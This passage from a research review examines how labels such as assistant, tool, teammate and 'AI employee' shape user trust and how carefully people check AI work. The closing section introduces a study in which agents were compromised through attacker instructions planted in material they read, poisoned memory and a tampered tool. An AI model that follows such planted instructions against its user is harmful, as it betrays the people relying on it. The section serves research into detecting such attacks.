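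Participant P5, a 62-year-old woman, became deeply attached to the device. She decorated it with white stones and a flower, said good morning and good night to it, and worried that it might not work again if she unplugged it. She trusted it to watch her sleep and alert her if she sleepwalked. "I probably trust her more than I trust a lot of people," she said. She also liked that Alexa, unlike her family, did not judge her.

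The card exercise doesn't clearly show that her attachment made her careless with data. She thought it appropriate for Amazon staff to receive three of the four types of data on the cards, though she hesitated about one. A 67-year-old man accepted the same three, and the paper doesn't report that he had a similar attachment. Both refused to let Amazon have their answers to a doctor's health questionnaire, as did everyone else.

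Naming the recipients brought out concerns that general questions had missed. A woman who had said she didn't care who knew what she was doing later rejected many of the proposed transfers. Another thought the maker of her exercise skill should not know what else she asked Alexa: "All they need is for me to do the exercise." Answering the questions was tiring, however, and they may have created some of the concerns as well as revealing them.

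### What people tell skills

For the more recent *Privacy by Voice*, Sabir and colleagues interviewed 21 Alexa users, about half of whom did not know that skills came from third parties. One woman who used a skill that played brown noise learned that it wasn't part of Alexa only when the interviewer had her check the app.

Most participants were happy to give non-sensitive information aloud but preferred a permission screen for anything sensitive. Some objected that a skill could get around the permission settings just by asking. Another said that in conversation "it's very easy to give out sensitive information in the flow". Participants described their own preferences and habits, and the researchers did not count what they disclosed.

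Estimates of how often skills ask for personal data vary widely. Sabir and colleagues cite an analysis of 65,000 skills that found suspicious data collection in 21.7 percent. *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant* (Seymour, Abdi and colleagues, 2024) cites another that tested about 35,000 skills in the US store and found only 65 that requested personal information in conversation. The first figure includes requests made through permissions, which explains part of the gap. A user who mistakes a skill for Amazon may therefore rarely hear a dubious spoken request.

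### Is the assistant role to blame?

None of these studies changed Alexa's role or description while keeping everything else the same, so the confusion could come from the idea of a single helper, from a voice that never changes, or from Amazon's brand on the speaker and the store.

Some evidence suggests that the assistant role isn't necessary. Sabir and colleagues cite research on wearable devices, such as fitness trackers, in which about half of users underestimated how many third-party apps had access to their data. People don't give a fitness tracker tasks as they would an assistant, but several companies are also behind the one product.

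The Jeopardy result suggests that the voice matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people also misread a screen that names the developer. The brand as an explanation fits what Zhang's participant said about the Echo. The assistant role best fits the older adults, who credited Alexa and barely thought of Amazon, though a talking device with a human name might have had the same effect without being called an assistant.

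An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people the same skills through a device described either as "your assistant" or as "a speaker that runs voice apps". Some people in each group would hear a clear announcement when another company takes over. If the announcement removed the confusion under both descriptions, the interface would be the main problem. If, despite the announcement, people with an "assistant" named the wrong recipient more often than people with a "speaker", the assistant role would also be contributing to the confusion.

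### Signs of who is speaking

The obvious remedy is to tell people when another company takes over. Major and colleagues suggested a chime or a different voice for third-party skills. They noted that 80 percent of participants recognized the Jeopardy skill, which used the voice of the show's host, Alex Trebek. But participants also knew that Jeopardy was a television show, so they may have recognized the skill from its name. *Hey Alexa, Who Am I Talking to?* tested several spoken indicators more directly and concluded that users would benefit from them.

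Sabir and colleagues tested which kinds of notice people would accept. They made videos of a to-do list skill that asked for either a phone number, which it needed to send reminders, or a home address, which it didn't need. A notice of about ten seconds, played before or after the request, explained that the skill's third-party developers would receive the information. The researchers made 20 versions, and each of the 160 participants rated five.

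People preferred a notice in Alexa's own voice that came before the request. For the phone number, a notice like this that didn't wait for an answer scored 4.03 out of 5, compared with 2.62 for the same notice in a different voice. For the unnecessary address, the highest-rated notice asked for permission before continuing and scored 3.93.

The study changed only the voice of the notice and kept the skill's voice the same, so it isn't evidence against giving skills their own voices. Amazon could have Alexa announce the handover and then give the skill a different voice, which would fit both sets of findings.

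The bigger gap is that participants rated the notices without being asked to decide whether to answer the skill. A useful notice would lead more people to withhold the address while still giving the phone number. The researchers already had both requests, so they could have measured this by letting participants respond with made-up details. Nobody knows whether the favorite notice makes people appropriately suspicious, makes them distrustful in general, or has no effect. "Third-party" describes most skills in the store, so the words alone don't help users tell harmless skills from harmful ones.

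Attackers could also imitate a chime meant to mark the return to Alexa, since Zhang and colleagues showed that a skill can play any audio file its developer chooses. Skills can't control the Echo's light, so a color reserved for third parties would be harder to fake. Major and colleagues doubt that people would notice the color. They base this on a study in which students listened to audio clips and had no light to see. None of the students who explained their judgments of system messages mentioned the light.

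In *Ignorance is Bliss?*, Seymour and Such (2023) studied explaining the system to users in advance, but this is unlikely to be enough by itself. Two-thirds of Major's participants failed to recognize the baseball skill as third-party, even though they had just learned about third-party skills.

### Alexa since these studies, and newer assistants

Amazon has fixed some of the problems on screen. After Zhang and colleagues sent it their findings, they saw that skill permissions were no longer on by default and users had to select each one. The login page for linking accounts also gave more detail about what the skill would receive. These changes make consent more deliberate, but they don't mark the point where a spoken conversation passes from Alexa to another company's skill. Google went further and ended support for third-party voice apps in 2023.

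Amazon introduced Alexa+, a version built on large language models, in 2025. The studies of Alexa described here did not test it, so their error rates may not apply to it. They also may not apply to chatbots that connect to other companies' apps. Like Alexa, these chatbots present the work of several companies under one assistant's name, but *PrivWeb*, the study of web agents, did not test whether people could name the company that received their data.

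A chatbot can at least show an app's name beside each answer, where the user can check it later. Judging by Alexa's permission screens, this will help only if people understand that the name belongs to a separate company. Researchers could test that understanding by repeating Major's question about Benji, asking users which companies have the information after an assistant uses a connected app.

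## Tool, support or teammate: experiments on role words

In the Alexa studies, the product kept the same name and role. Other researchers have changed the description, usually by giving separate groups the same short account of an AI system with one word or passage replaced. Most measured attitudes such as trust, and a few also measured what people did.

### Ten names for a decision-making system

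Before ChatGPT appeared, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) noted in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* that studies of automated decisions used many names for much the same thing. They tested ten: algorithm, artificial intelligence, automated system, computer, computer program, decision support system, machine learning, robot, sophisticated statistical model and technical system. Each of 397 people saw one name, with no further description, and rated what it stood for.

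The choice of name accounted for 44 percent of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 18 percent in how competent it seemed, and 14 percent in how human-like it seemed. But a computer really is more familiar than a statistical model, and participants had no other information, so they may have pictured different things rather than one system under different names. The name had no significant effect on whether people thought the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human led people to group all the names together as "not a human".

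In their second study, 622 people read a short story in which either a manager or software made a decision about a worker called Chris. The software's name varied among six terms, but its job in each story stayed the same. In one story, Chris was assigned a machine part to check, and in the other, his performance was evaluated from recordings of his calls with customers. Overall, "algorithm" and "sophisticated statistical model" got higher ratings for trust and fairness than "artificial intelligence" did. But the effect depended on the task. Of the six terms, "sophisticated statistical model" scored best when the software evaluated Chris's performance and worst when it assigned his work.

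The choice of term could also change a study's conclusion. When the task was assigning work, people trusted an "algorithm" significantly less than a manager, but the difference was not significant for a "computer program" or a "robot". With only about 44 people per version, though, a term could reach or miss significance by chance. The study found no effect of the term on a seven-question measure of procedural justice, which should be less noisy than the single questions on trust and fairness.

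### Planning without feeling

"Teammate" may affect users differently from "algorithm" because it suggests a partner with its own aims. Psychologists study these impressions under the name "mind perception", which they usually divide into two parts: *agency*, the capacity to reason, plan and pursue goals, and *experience*, the capacity to feel emotions and sensations. Researchers ask people to what extent a system can, for example, plan, remember, feel fear or enjoy things, and then test which answers correlate.

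People generally credit AI with some agency but very little experience. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten abilities, such as planning and memory, and ten feelings, such as fear and happiness. The average rating was 59 for the abilities and 12 for the feelings.

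Agency can also make a system seem dangerous. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The Sentience Institute reports that sentience had a greater effect on whether people thought the AI had a mind, while autonomy had a greater effect on how threatening it seemed. A role word that implies independent action could therefore make software seem both more capable and more worrying. But a general sense of threat is only part of a threat model, since it doesn't show whether people were thinking of the software, its vendor or an outside attacker.

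### From "tool" to "teammate"

*What's in a Name?* (Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson, *Human Factors*, June 2026) tests whether mind perception explains the effect of role words. It combines a survey of workers with two experiments on students.

In the survey, 751 American employees who used AI at least weekly each chose one system from their work and rated how far they considered it a tool, a support and a teammate. Those who saw it more as a teammate credited it with more agency and experience, and these links were stronger than the ones for "tool". Workers who saw more agency in the AI also found it more useful and easier to use. Cognitive trust, the belief that the AI was reliable, rose with both perceived agency and perceived experience, while affective trust, the belief that it cared about them, rose only with perceived experience.

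In the first experiment, 485 undergraduates imagined a newcomer joining their team. The newcomer was either a person or an AI, described as either a "teammate" or a "support". Participants rated the AI teammate 4.68 out of 7 for agency and the AI support 4.35, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). The word made no difference to agency ratings for human newcomers, perhaps because people assume that a human colleague can plan. It had no significant effect on ratings of experience.

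The second experiment used only an AI newcomer and a starker contrast, "teammate" against "tool", with 505 undergraduates. This time "teammate" raised both agency and experience. The students also rated how useful the AI would be, how easy it would be to interact with, and how much they intended to interact with it. Harris-Watson and colleagues call these three ratings acceptance, and they used a model to separate two ways in which the word could affect them. In simplified form, with the label equal to 1 for "teammate" and 0 for "tool", the model is

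agency = *a* × label + other influences

acceptance = *b* × agency + *c* × label + other influences.

The product *a* × *b* is the *indirect effect*: the word makes people see more agency, and people who see more agency are more accepting. The *direct effect*, *c*, is whatever difference between the two groups remains after allowing for mind perception. The results, in points on the rating scales, were:

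| Rating | Indirect effect through agency | Direct effect of "teammate" |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 |
| Intention to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 |

The two effects went in opposite directions and add up to −0.17, −0.33 and −0.22, although the full model also had a path through experience that would change these totals. In a plain comparison, the groups did not differ significantly on two of the three ratings. Calling the AI a teammate therefore brought no clear overall gain in acceptance, even though it made the AI seem more capable of planning.

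The split between direct and indirect effects is also less certain than the overall difference between the groups. The researchers assigned the label at random, but they could not assign how much agency people saw. A student who likes technology may see more agency in an AI and expect it to be more useful, whatever its label. The model would then overestimate *b*. Since the direct and indirect effects must add up to the observed difference between the groups, the estimate of the direct effect would be too negative.

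The negative effect did not appear consistently across the three studies, but if it is real, fear may explain it. Harris-Watson told Hoffa in *Teammate or tool?*, a Purdue University article, that people are often scared of AI teammates because the idea makes them think about their job security and whether they are being devalued. The experiment did not measure this fear, and the students were imagining a team, so they had no real job to lose. A simpler explanation is that "tool" suggests something built to be easy to use, which would fit the large drop in ease of interaction.

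### Seeing a teammate and being told about one

In the survey, seeing an AI as a teammate was associated only with higher acceptance. Harris-Watson and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing the role a person believes an AI has from the role someone else assigns it. A worker whose AI saves an hour a day may come to think of it as a teammate because it is useful. An employer's announcement that the AI is a teammate gives workers no such reason to believe it.

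Describing an AI as a teammate sometimes does little to make people see it as one. In *Working With AI* (Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues, 2026), 217 people imagined a working day in recruitment or research. About 150 read about an AI described as either a tool or a teammate, and the rest read about a human assistant. Besides the different label, the teammate version had the person and the AI communicate and depend on each other. Yet on a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), people placed the "teammate" at 30.6 and the "tool" at 27.7, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.42). Most participants still saw the AI as a tool, though a sample this small would often miss a modest effect.

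Hoffmann and colleagues then compared people by how they saw the AI, regardless of which description they had read. Those who saw it more as a teammate reported much more team cohesion, the sense of belonging to a unit, with a correlation of 0.80. Part of this correlation arises because the two measures use similar questions. People who agree that "The AI and I together form a social unit", an item measuring the teammate view, will tend to agree that "I have a good relationship with the AI", an item measuring cohesion.

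### Why the results differ

Presenting an AI as a teammate can raise trust in it. In *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences*, Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues (2025) had 778 people work live with a commercial language model on a shared task, presenting the model to some as a tool and to others as a teammate. The teammate group trusted the model more and expressed more positive sentiment when talking to it. People's earlier experience with AI still predicted how they saw their AI teammate.

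Live use makes this result more realistic but harder to interpret. Language models respond to the tone of what people write. If the teammate group wrote more warmly, it may have received different replies, which may have raised trust. The presentation would still have caused that increase, but partly through the model's behavior.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) divided 470 participants into four groups. Three groups each watched a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth saw no video. The companion video led people to credit the models with more thinking and feeling. But trust in the models' output was highest after the tool video, at 4.77 out of 7, and lowest after the companion video, at 4.31.

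| Study | What changed | Who took part | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues | A term in a short story | 622 people online | Trust and fairness varied with term and task |
| Harris-Watson and colleagues | "Teammate" or "tool" in a short story | 505 students | More perceived agency, no clear gain in acceptance |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | A fuller description of a working day | About 150 people | No clear change in how people saw the AI |
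| Flathmann and colleagues | Presentation before live work | 778 people online | More trust in the teammate |
| Chen and colleagues | A short video | 470 people online | More trust after "tool" than "companion" |

Realism alone doesn't explain the pattern. Flathmann and colleagues found a clear effect on trust in live work, while Hoffmann and colleagues found almost none with an imagined AI. This is the opposite of what we would expect if labels mattered most in short stories, where people have little else to judge by, and faded with use. Chen and colleagues did see some fading in a later study, where people who had watched the companion video credited language models with less thinking ability if they had already used a model's answers to complete a task.

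The length of the description doesn't explain the difference either, because one word changed perceived agency among Harris-Watson's students, while a fuller description changed little among Hoffmann's participants. Sample size probably explains some of it, since Flathmann and colleagues had about five times as many participants as Hoffmann and colleagues. The roles also differ. A companion offers company rather than help with a job, as a teammate does, so "companion" may do less to suggest that a model's factual answers are reliable. Because the studies differ in several of these ways at once, comparing them can't show which one matters.

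### Trust ratings and behavior

People's ratings of an AI don't always match how they use it. Colombatto's 410 participants rated ChatGPT's mind and answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. Some did the rating first, and others did the questions first. After each answer, they saw advice labeled as ChatGPT's and could change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had taken the same quiz earlier, which let the researchers control it.

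When ChatGPT's advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58 percent of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent switched more often, while those who credited it with more feeling switched slightly less. People who thought it might be conscious reported more general trust in its advice (a correlation of 0.25) but were, if anything, a little less likely to take it (−0.10). Colombatto and colleagues gave everyone the same description of ChatGPT, so these are correlations with beliefs people already held, not effects of a label.

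General trust in ChatGPT's advice still had a correlation of 0.41 with switching, so it accounted for about 17 percent (0.41 squared) of the differences between people in how often they took the advice. Trust on this particular task accounted for about 34 percent. Neither kind of trust made people more discerning as a group. Those who received more accurate advice did not take it significantly more often, and average accuracy was about 63 percent both before and after the advice.

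Chen and colleagues also tested behavior, with 604 new participants. After the videos, people answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta, which contradicted itself in half of its answers. The four groups agreed with Theta about equally often, between 74 and 77 percent of the time. But the group that had watched the machine video reacted more strongly to the contradictions. It agreed with 87 percent of Theta's consistent answers and 57 percent of its inconsistent ones, a gap of 30 percentage points, compared with 23 points across all participants.

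This is closer to appropriate suspicion than a general fall in trust would be, because the machine group doubted answers that contradicted each other, which is a warning sign. However, contradictory answers were correct as often as consistent ones in this experiment, so the extra doubt did not help participants tell true answers from false ones. The video also explained how language models produce text, and that explanation may have influenced participants more than the word "machine" did.

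None of these trust ratings measures what access people would grant. Someone might follow ChatGPT's advice about the population of Colombia and still refuse to connect it to an inbox. Harris-Watson's trust scale did include whether people would tell the AI something they wanted to keep from others, but in the experiments people were only saying what they would do with an imaginary system. At Harvard, people let one robot into a building much more often than another, but gave the two almost the same trust ratings afterward. The studies also did not measure how carefully people checked finished work, which an experiment on AI "employees" has measured.

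### The missing word

None of these experiments isolates the word "assistant". It isn't among Langer's ten terms, and the later experiments compare machines, tools, supports, companions and teammates. Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that "support" or "assistant" might bring some of the benefits of "teammate" without the risks. But they didn't use "assistant" in either of their experiments, and they compared "support" only with "teammate".

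"Assistant" may also suggest a rank, which "tool" and "teammate" do not. Yanit (2025) notes earlier research in which people associated higher-status AI with more competence, but adds that the link between AI job titles, perceived competence and willingness to use a system remains largely unexplored. If people read "assistant" as a junior title, they might expect less of the software and check it more, but if they take the word to imply loyal service, they might check it less. Results for "teammate" can't show which happens.

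People can think of software as an assistant even when it isn't called one. In *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?* (Liu, Ma and Yao, 2026), 345 business students shopped for headphones using a keyword search page, an AI summary or a simulated chatbot, all offering the same products. The students then chose as many descriptions of the system's role as they liked, and the researchers sorted them into three groups by their choices. In two of the groups, everyone had picked "assistant". These two groups included 79 percent of the students who used the chatbot and 52 percent of those who used keyword search. Many users might therefore still think of a chatbot as an assistant after the company stopped calling it one.

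## Identical work reviewed under different labels

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a role label changes how carefully people check finished work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, managers all searched the same documents for errors after reading that an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee had drafted them. The full statistical results are in a preliminary draft dated March 2026. A revised version with the same headline result followed in July, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

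Emma Wiles, of Boston University, and her co-authors at Boston Consulting Group first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Twenty-three percent said their organization listed AI agents on its organizational or workflow chart, and 31 percent said their organization's leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate.

Wiles and colleagues use "AI employee" to mean an agent with a standing role, such as a set of tasks, access to data or some authority to act. It often uses the same technology as an agent that one person operates. Their example is an invented finance agent, Heath Ledger, which matches invoices to purchase orders and recommends whether to pay. A human manager has to approve each payment, but this protects the company only if the manager checks Heath Ledger's work closely.

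### Three accounts of who wrote the drafts

About a week after the survey, in January 2026, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. The researchers randomly gave each manager one of three accounts of where the drafts came from. The versions for finance managers differed as follows:

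| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | None | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Who drafted the budgets | The manager, using the tool | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Time in use or on the team | "Recently started using" | Six months | Six months |
| Reports to the manager | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| On the organizational chart | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Managers analyzed | 261 | 274 | 278 |

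### Scoring a review

A reviewer can miss errors or flag text that is correct. *Recall* is the share of all errors that the reviewer finds, and *precision* is the share of the reviewer's flags that mark real errors. Wiles and colleagues combined them into one accuracy score, F1, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a set of documents contains 20 errors. A manager flags ten passages, and seven of them are real errors. Precision is 7/10 = 0.70, recall is 7/20 = 0.35, and F1 is 0.47. A second manager also flags ten passages, but only six are real errors. Precision is 0.60, recall is 0.30, and F1 is 0.40.

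Flagging passages indiscriminately also lowers the score. If the documents had 100 passages and a manager flagged them all, recall would be perfect, but precision would be 0.20 and F1 only 0.33.

Managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's drafts averaged 0.70 for precision, 0.41 for recall and 0.48 for F1, which means they missed more than half of the errors on average. Managers did about equally badly on average under the other two labels, so inspection was already weak apart from any effect of the label.

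### No average effect, and a large one in a subgroup

Across all 813 managers, calling the AI an employee rather than a tool had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The accuracy score fell by 0.003 (95 percent confidence interval −0.040 to 0.034). The largest drop in that range is only about 8 percent, so the experiment was large enough to rule out a big average effect on accuracy.

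Wiles and colleagues then split managers by whether their organizations already listed AI agents on a chart. The table gives the effect of "AI employee" compared with "AI tool" in each group. The p-values, calculated from the draft's standard errors, test whether the effect differed between the two groups.

| Outcome | All managers | No AI on chart | AI on chart | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
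| Accuracy (F1) | −0.003 | +0.015 | −0.069 | 0.03 |
| Asked for further review at a risk (percentage points) | +2.2 | −3.1 | +22.0 | 0.004 |
| Accountability given to oneself (points out of 100) | −1.5 | +0.5 | −9.3 | 0.06 |
| Accountability given to the AI (points out of 100) | +3.1 | +1.7 | +8.4 | 0.08 |

In organizations that list AI on an org chart, the accuracy score fell from 0.44 to about 0.37, a drop about as large as the gap between the two managers in the example. Recall fell from 37 to 30 percent and precision from 70 to 62 percent. The managers were therefore worse at telling errors from correct text, as well as flagging less, although the evidence for the drop in precision is weaker.

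This doesn't show in the whole-sample figure because the subgroup is small. Weighting −0.069 by 23 percent and +0.015 by 77 percent gives an average of about −0.004, which is close to zero.

Wiles and colleagues argue that the label matters only where it is believable. A manager who has never seen an AI on an org chart may treat "AI employee" as empty talk, while one whose company has such agents knows what supervising one would mean. They suggest that checking a tool's output feels like checking your own work, whereas an employee's mistakes seem to be the employee's own.

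### What the subgroup can support

The comparison within the subgroup is fair. Managers answered the question about charts before they read about ALEX-3, so the label can't have influenced who was in the subgroup, and each manager was randomly assigned an account to read. But if the 23 percent share held among the 813, the subgroup had only about 190 managers, or some 60 per account. Even fewer had an accuracy score, since 100 of the 813 lacked one.

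Wiles and colleagues also tested directly whether the effect differed between the two groups. This is the right test, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two effects barely differ. The difference is reasonably clear for accuracy and clearer for further review, but it is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold for the two accountability measures.

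The more groups researchers compare, the more likely it is that one will stand out by chance. The draft also reports the same four outcomes with managers split by daily AI use, by industry and by firm size, which makes 16 tests in all. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, so a result would need a p-value below about 0.003, and even the result for further review narrowly misses that threshold. That standard is harsh here because the outcomes overlap and the researchers ran the other three splits to rule out rival explanations, not to look for effects.

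It therefore matters whether the researchers planned the chart comparison in advance. Bedard (2026) registered the experiment before it began, in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*. The public entry lists five groups of outcomes, including error detection and requests for further review, but doesn't mention charts. The detailed analysis plan is not public. Heil (2026) discusses a later version of the paper in a blog post also called *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, and notes that the chart comparison was not the primary one the researchers had registered.

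None of the other splits reproduced the full pattern, which supports the researchers' explanation. But the split by firm size complicates the accountability result. In firms with up to about 1,000 employees, the employee label moved 5.5 points of accountability to the AI (p = 0.006), while in larger firms it moved less than one point. AI agents appear on charts more often in large firms, so the chart may not be what makes people assign responsibility to software.

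The subgroup result also can't show that putting an AI on the org chart changes how managers check its work, because companies chose whether to do so. At those that did, more respondents were middle managers (43 percent, against 30 percent elsewhere), and leaders were about twice as likely to call AI a teammate. Differences like these could explain why the label mattered there. To test the effect of the chart, researchers would have to persuade companies to add agents to the charts of only some departments, chosen at random.

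A simpler next step would be to repeat the experiment only with managers who have AI on their charts. If the true drop in accuracy is 0.07, about 140 managers per account would be enough to detect it four times out of five. The original subgroup had fewer than half that number, and significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the effect.

### What changed besides the word

The descriptions of ALEX-3 and the AI tool differ in much more than the word "employee". ALEX-3 has a name, a reporting line and six months on the team, while the manager has only recently started using the tool. A manager would be sensible to check a new tool more closely than a system with a six-month record, whatever either was called.

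The biggest difference between the groups is who they were told had drafted the budgets. Managers in the tool group read that they had produced the budgets themselves with the tool's help, while those in the ALEX-3 group read that somebody else had. Wiles and colleagues treat doing the drafting as part of what it means to be an employee, but many products with helpful titles don't draft work on their own. If a company renames its writing tool an "AI colleague" and managers still type every request, the drafter hasn't changed, and the experiment doesn't predict what would happen.

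The human Alex helps narrow down the causes. Alex also has a name, six months on the team, a place on the org chart and sole responsibility for the draft. If those features alone made managers careless, their accuracy should have fallen for Alex too. In organizations with AI on an org chart, managers' accuracy was about 0.05 higher for Alex than for the tool, and their requests for further review were 14 percentage points lower. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that delegating doesn't always make managers check less.

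That leaves the combination of AI and employee. The same details could mean something different when they describe software. According to HCAMag, one reason is that managers assume their organization would not have assigned them a bad AI employee. If so, they are trusting their employer to have tested ALEX-3, and they need not think of it as a colleague with a mind. They would be careless only if the employer hadn't tested it.

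A stricter experiment would call ALEX-3 either "an AI tool" or "an AI employee" and keep everything else the same, including its six months of service and its authorship of the drafts. A third version could use "an AI assistant", the most common label, which is still untested. A separate experiment could vary whether the manager or ALEX-3 had written the draft.

Researchers who repeat the experiment should also check that participants take in the description. In the original, about 76 percent of the tool group and 89 percent of the ALEX-3 group could correctly say afterward who had drafted the documents. Some managers had missed or forgotten the difference being tested, which would tend to shrink any effect.

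### Asking for another reviewer

After the review, the researchers asked managers whether they wanted someone else to check the documents too, and almost everyone said yes. They then asked again with a reward at stake. Managers who said yes gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who said no kept the tickets they had.

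In organizations with AI on the org chart, half of the tool group took this bet, compared with about 72 percent of the ALEX-3 group. Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, called this "passing the buck" in Rogelberg's Fortune article, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026). According to Heil, the later version of the paper calls it a "hot potato" effect.

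But asking for another reviewer was usually the winning choice. The average manager in the tool group caught 41 percent of the errors, and in the subgroup the employee label reduced that share to about 30 percent. The label also raised the share of managers in the subgroup whose decision matched their actual performance by about 17 percentage points. That doesn't prove the managers knew how badly they had done, because the match would improve if more of them asked for another reviewer for any reason. Their decisions did not match their own assessments of their performance any better, which is some evidence against self-knowledge as the cause.

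No second reviewer looked at the documents, so nobody knows whether the extra requests for a second review would have made up for the weaker checking. A rough calculation shows that they could have, assuming that a second reviewer finds 37 percent of the remaining errors and that managers of all abilities are equally likely to ask for one.

- Under "AI tool", the manager finds 37 percent of errors, and a second reviewer would bring the total to about 60 percent. Half of the managers ask for one, so on average the company catches about 49 percent.
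- Under "AI employee", the manager finds 30 percent, and a second reviewer would bring the total to about 56 percent. Seventy-two percent ask for one, so the company again catches about 49 percent.

On these assumptions, no more errors get through under the employee label, but the work of finding them shifts to colleagues, which adds 22 reviews for every 100 managers. In practice, errors that one person misses are probably harder for the next person to find too, and a colleague who believes the manager has already checked the document may read it less carefully. Either effect would leave the company worse off under the employee label.

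### How the result became "18% fewer errors"

BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a public summary of the researchers' article in Harvard Business Review, describes a study of more than 1,200 managers who identified 18 percent fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee. It does not mention that the average effect was close to zero or that the drop occurred in one subgroup. The number of managers is also misleading, because more than 1,200 answered the survey but only 813 were in the experiment's final analysis, and about 190 of those belonged to that subgroup.

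The reported percentage varies between accounts. The March draft gives a 16 percent drop, which is the fall in F1 (0.069) divided by the subgroup's starting score (0.44). HCAMag gives the same figure for the July version, and Heil gives 17 percent. The share of errors that managers found fell by 19 percent in the draft, from 37 to 30 percent. These percentages all describe a similar change, but "seven fewer errors caught out of every 100" is easier to interpret.

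Rogelberg also presents the subgroup result as if it applied to everyone in the ALEX-3 group, and adds that this group was more worried about being replaced by AI and had less trust in how employers would use it. In the March draft, the label had no detectable effect on worries about job security, and the share of worried managers changed by less than one percentage point. The claims about worry and trust may come from the survey, in which managers whose leaders called AI a teammate or employee reported more worry and less trust. The survey result is a correlation between companies' messages and managers' attitudes, which the random assignment of labels does not explain.

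Other coverage was more careful. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, written for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Krass explains that the overall differences were not significant and that the effect came from one subgroup. HCAMag opens by claiming that managers become less careful as soon as they start thinking of AI as a coworker, but later reports that the label barely affected most of them.

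The full results give most firms little reason to expect that dropping the word "employee" would improve their checking, although the 18 percent figure alone suggests that any firm could benefit. The full results also suggest a possible problem for the minority of firms that have already given AI a formal position.

Wiles and colleagues recommend that these organizations make a named person accountable for each agent and set minimum standards for reviewing important work. Both recommendations are reasonable, but the experiment didn't test them. A test could add one sentence to the ALEX-3 account telling managers that they will answer for any errors. If it worked, recall would recover without precision falling. If managers flagged more of everything, the sentence would have made them more anxious but no better at reviewing.

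### Code with an AI label

Programmers also review other people's work, and a change to shared code often needs a colleague's approval before it goes in. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how programmers oversee AI agents, describes two studies of such reviews.

Salerno and colleagues tracked the eye movements of developers as they reviewed code, some of it labeled as written by a large language model. The developers looked longer at the labeled code and changed how they reviewed it, but did not review it more thoroughly overall. The researchers note a gap between what the reviewers said they intended to do and what they did.

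People may look longer because they are suspicious, curious, or unfamiliar with the code. Whatever the reason, a label can attract attention without improving inspection, so viewing time alone might wrongly suggest that the label made people more careful. Self-reports have a similar weakness. In the ALEX-3 experiment, managers rated how much knowing the source had affected their review. Within the subgroup, the tool and AI-employee groups gave almost the same average rating. Accuracy was lower in the AI-employee group, but if the label caused this, the managers don't seem to have noticed its effect.

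The two labels differ, however. "Written by a language model" identifies only where the code came from, and may remind reviewers that a machine can make odd mistakes. "AI employee" gives the software a role, which suggests that someone has already taken responsibility for the work. An assistant label could have either effect, depending on whether people notice the AI or the job title.

The other study used real software projects rather than an imagined office. Gao and colleagues compared *pull requests* (proposed changes to shared code) and found that those with an AI co-author were merged faster than human-only ones and received fewer recorded comments and reviews. We would expect this if reviewers had relaxed.

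But the two sets of changes were not identical work. Programmers may give AI smaller or more routine jobs, which need less discussion. The human co-author may have checked the AI's code before submitting it, leaving no record of that inspection. A reviewer can also run the code and approve it without writing a comment. Fewer comments are therefore weak evidence of less checking, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of crediting the AI.

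Researchers could combine the strengths of these studies by placing the same code changes, some with planted bugs, in a team's normal review queue with the team's consent. They would randomly credit each change to a person, an "AI tool" or an "AI teammate", then count the bugs that reviewers caught and the correct changes they rejected. They would also need to follow each change through any second review, because the ALEX-3 experiment does not show whether a colleague would have found the bugs that the first reviewer missed.

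## Working with an agent that an attacker has compromised

The managers who reviewed ALEX-3's budgets were looking for ordinary mistakes. An agent can also produce bad work because an outsider has altered its data, memory or tools to make it work against its user. A *compromised agent* keeps its name and still does most of its job, so the user has little reason to suspect a change.

In February 2026 Li and colleagues published a study of whether people notice when an agent they are working with has been compromised. They built a platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), compromised its agents in advance, and recruited 303 people online to work with the agents.

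### Nine tasks, each with an attack

The nine tasks were writing cover letters, ranking job candidates, scoring a depression questionnaire, judging a programmer's code, answering a question by web search, choosing a software package, booking appointments and travel, answering email, and comparing fares. Each person did three of them. In five tasks, the agent read material that contained an attacker's instructions. In three, the weakness was in the agent's memory, and in one, an attacker had tampered with a tool.

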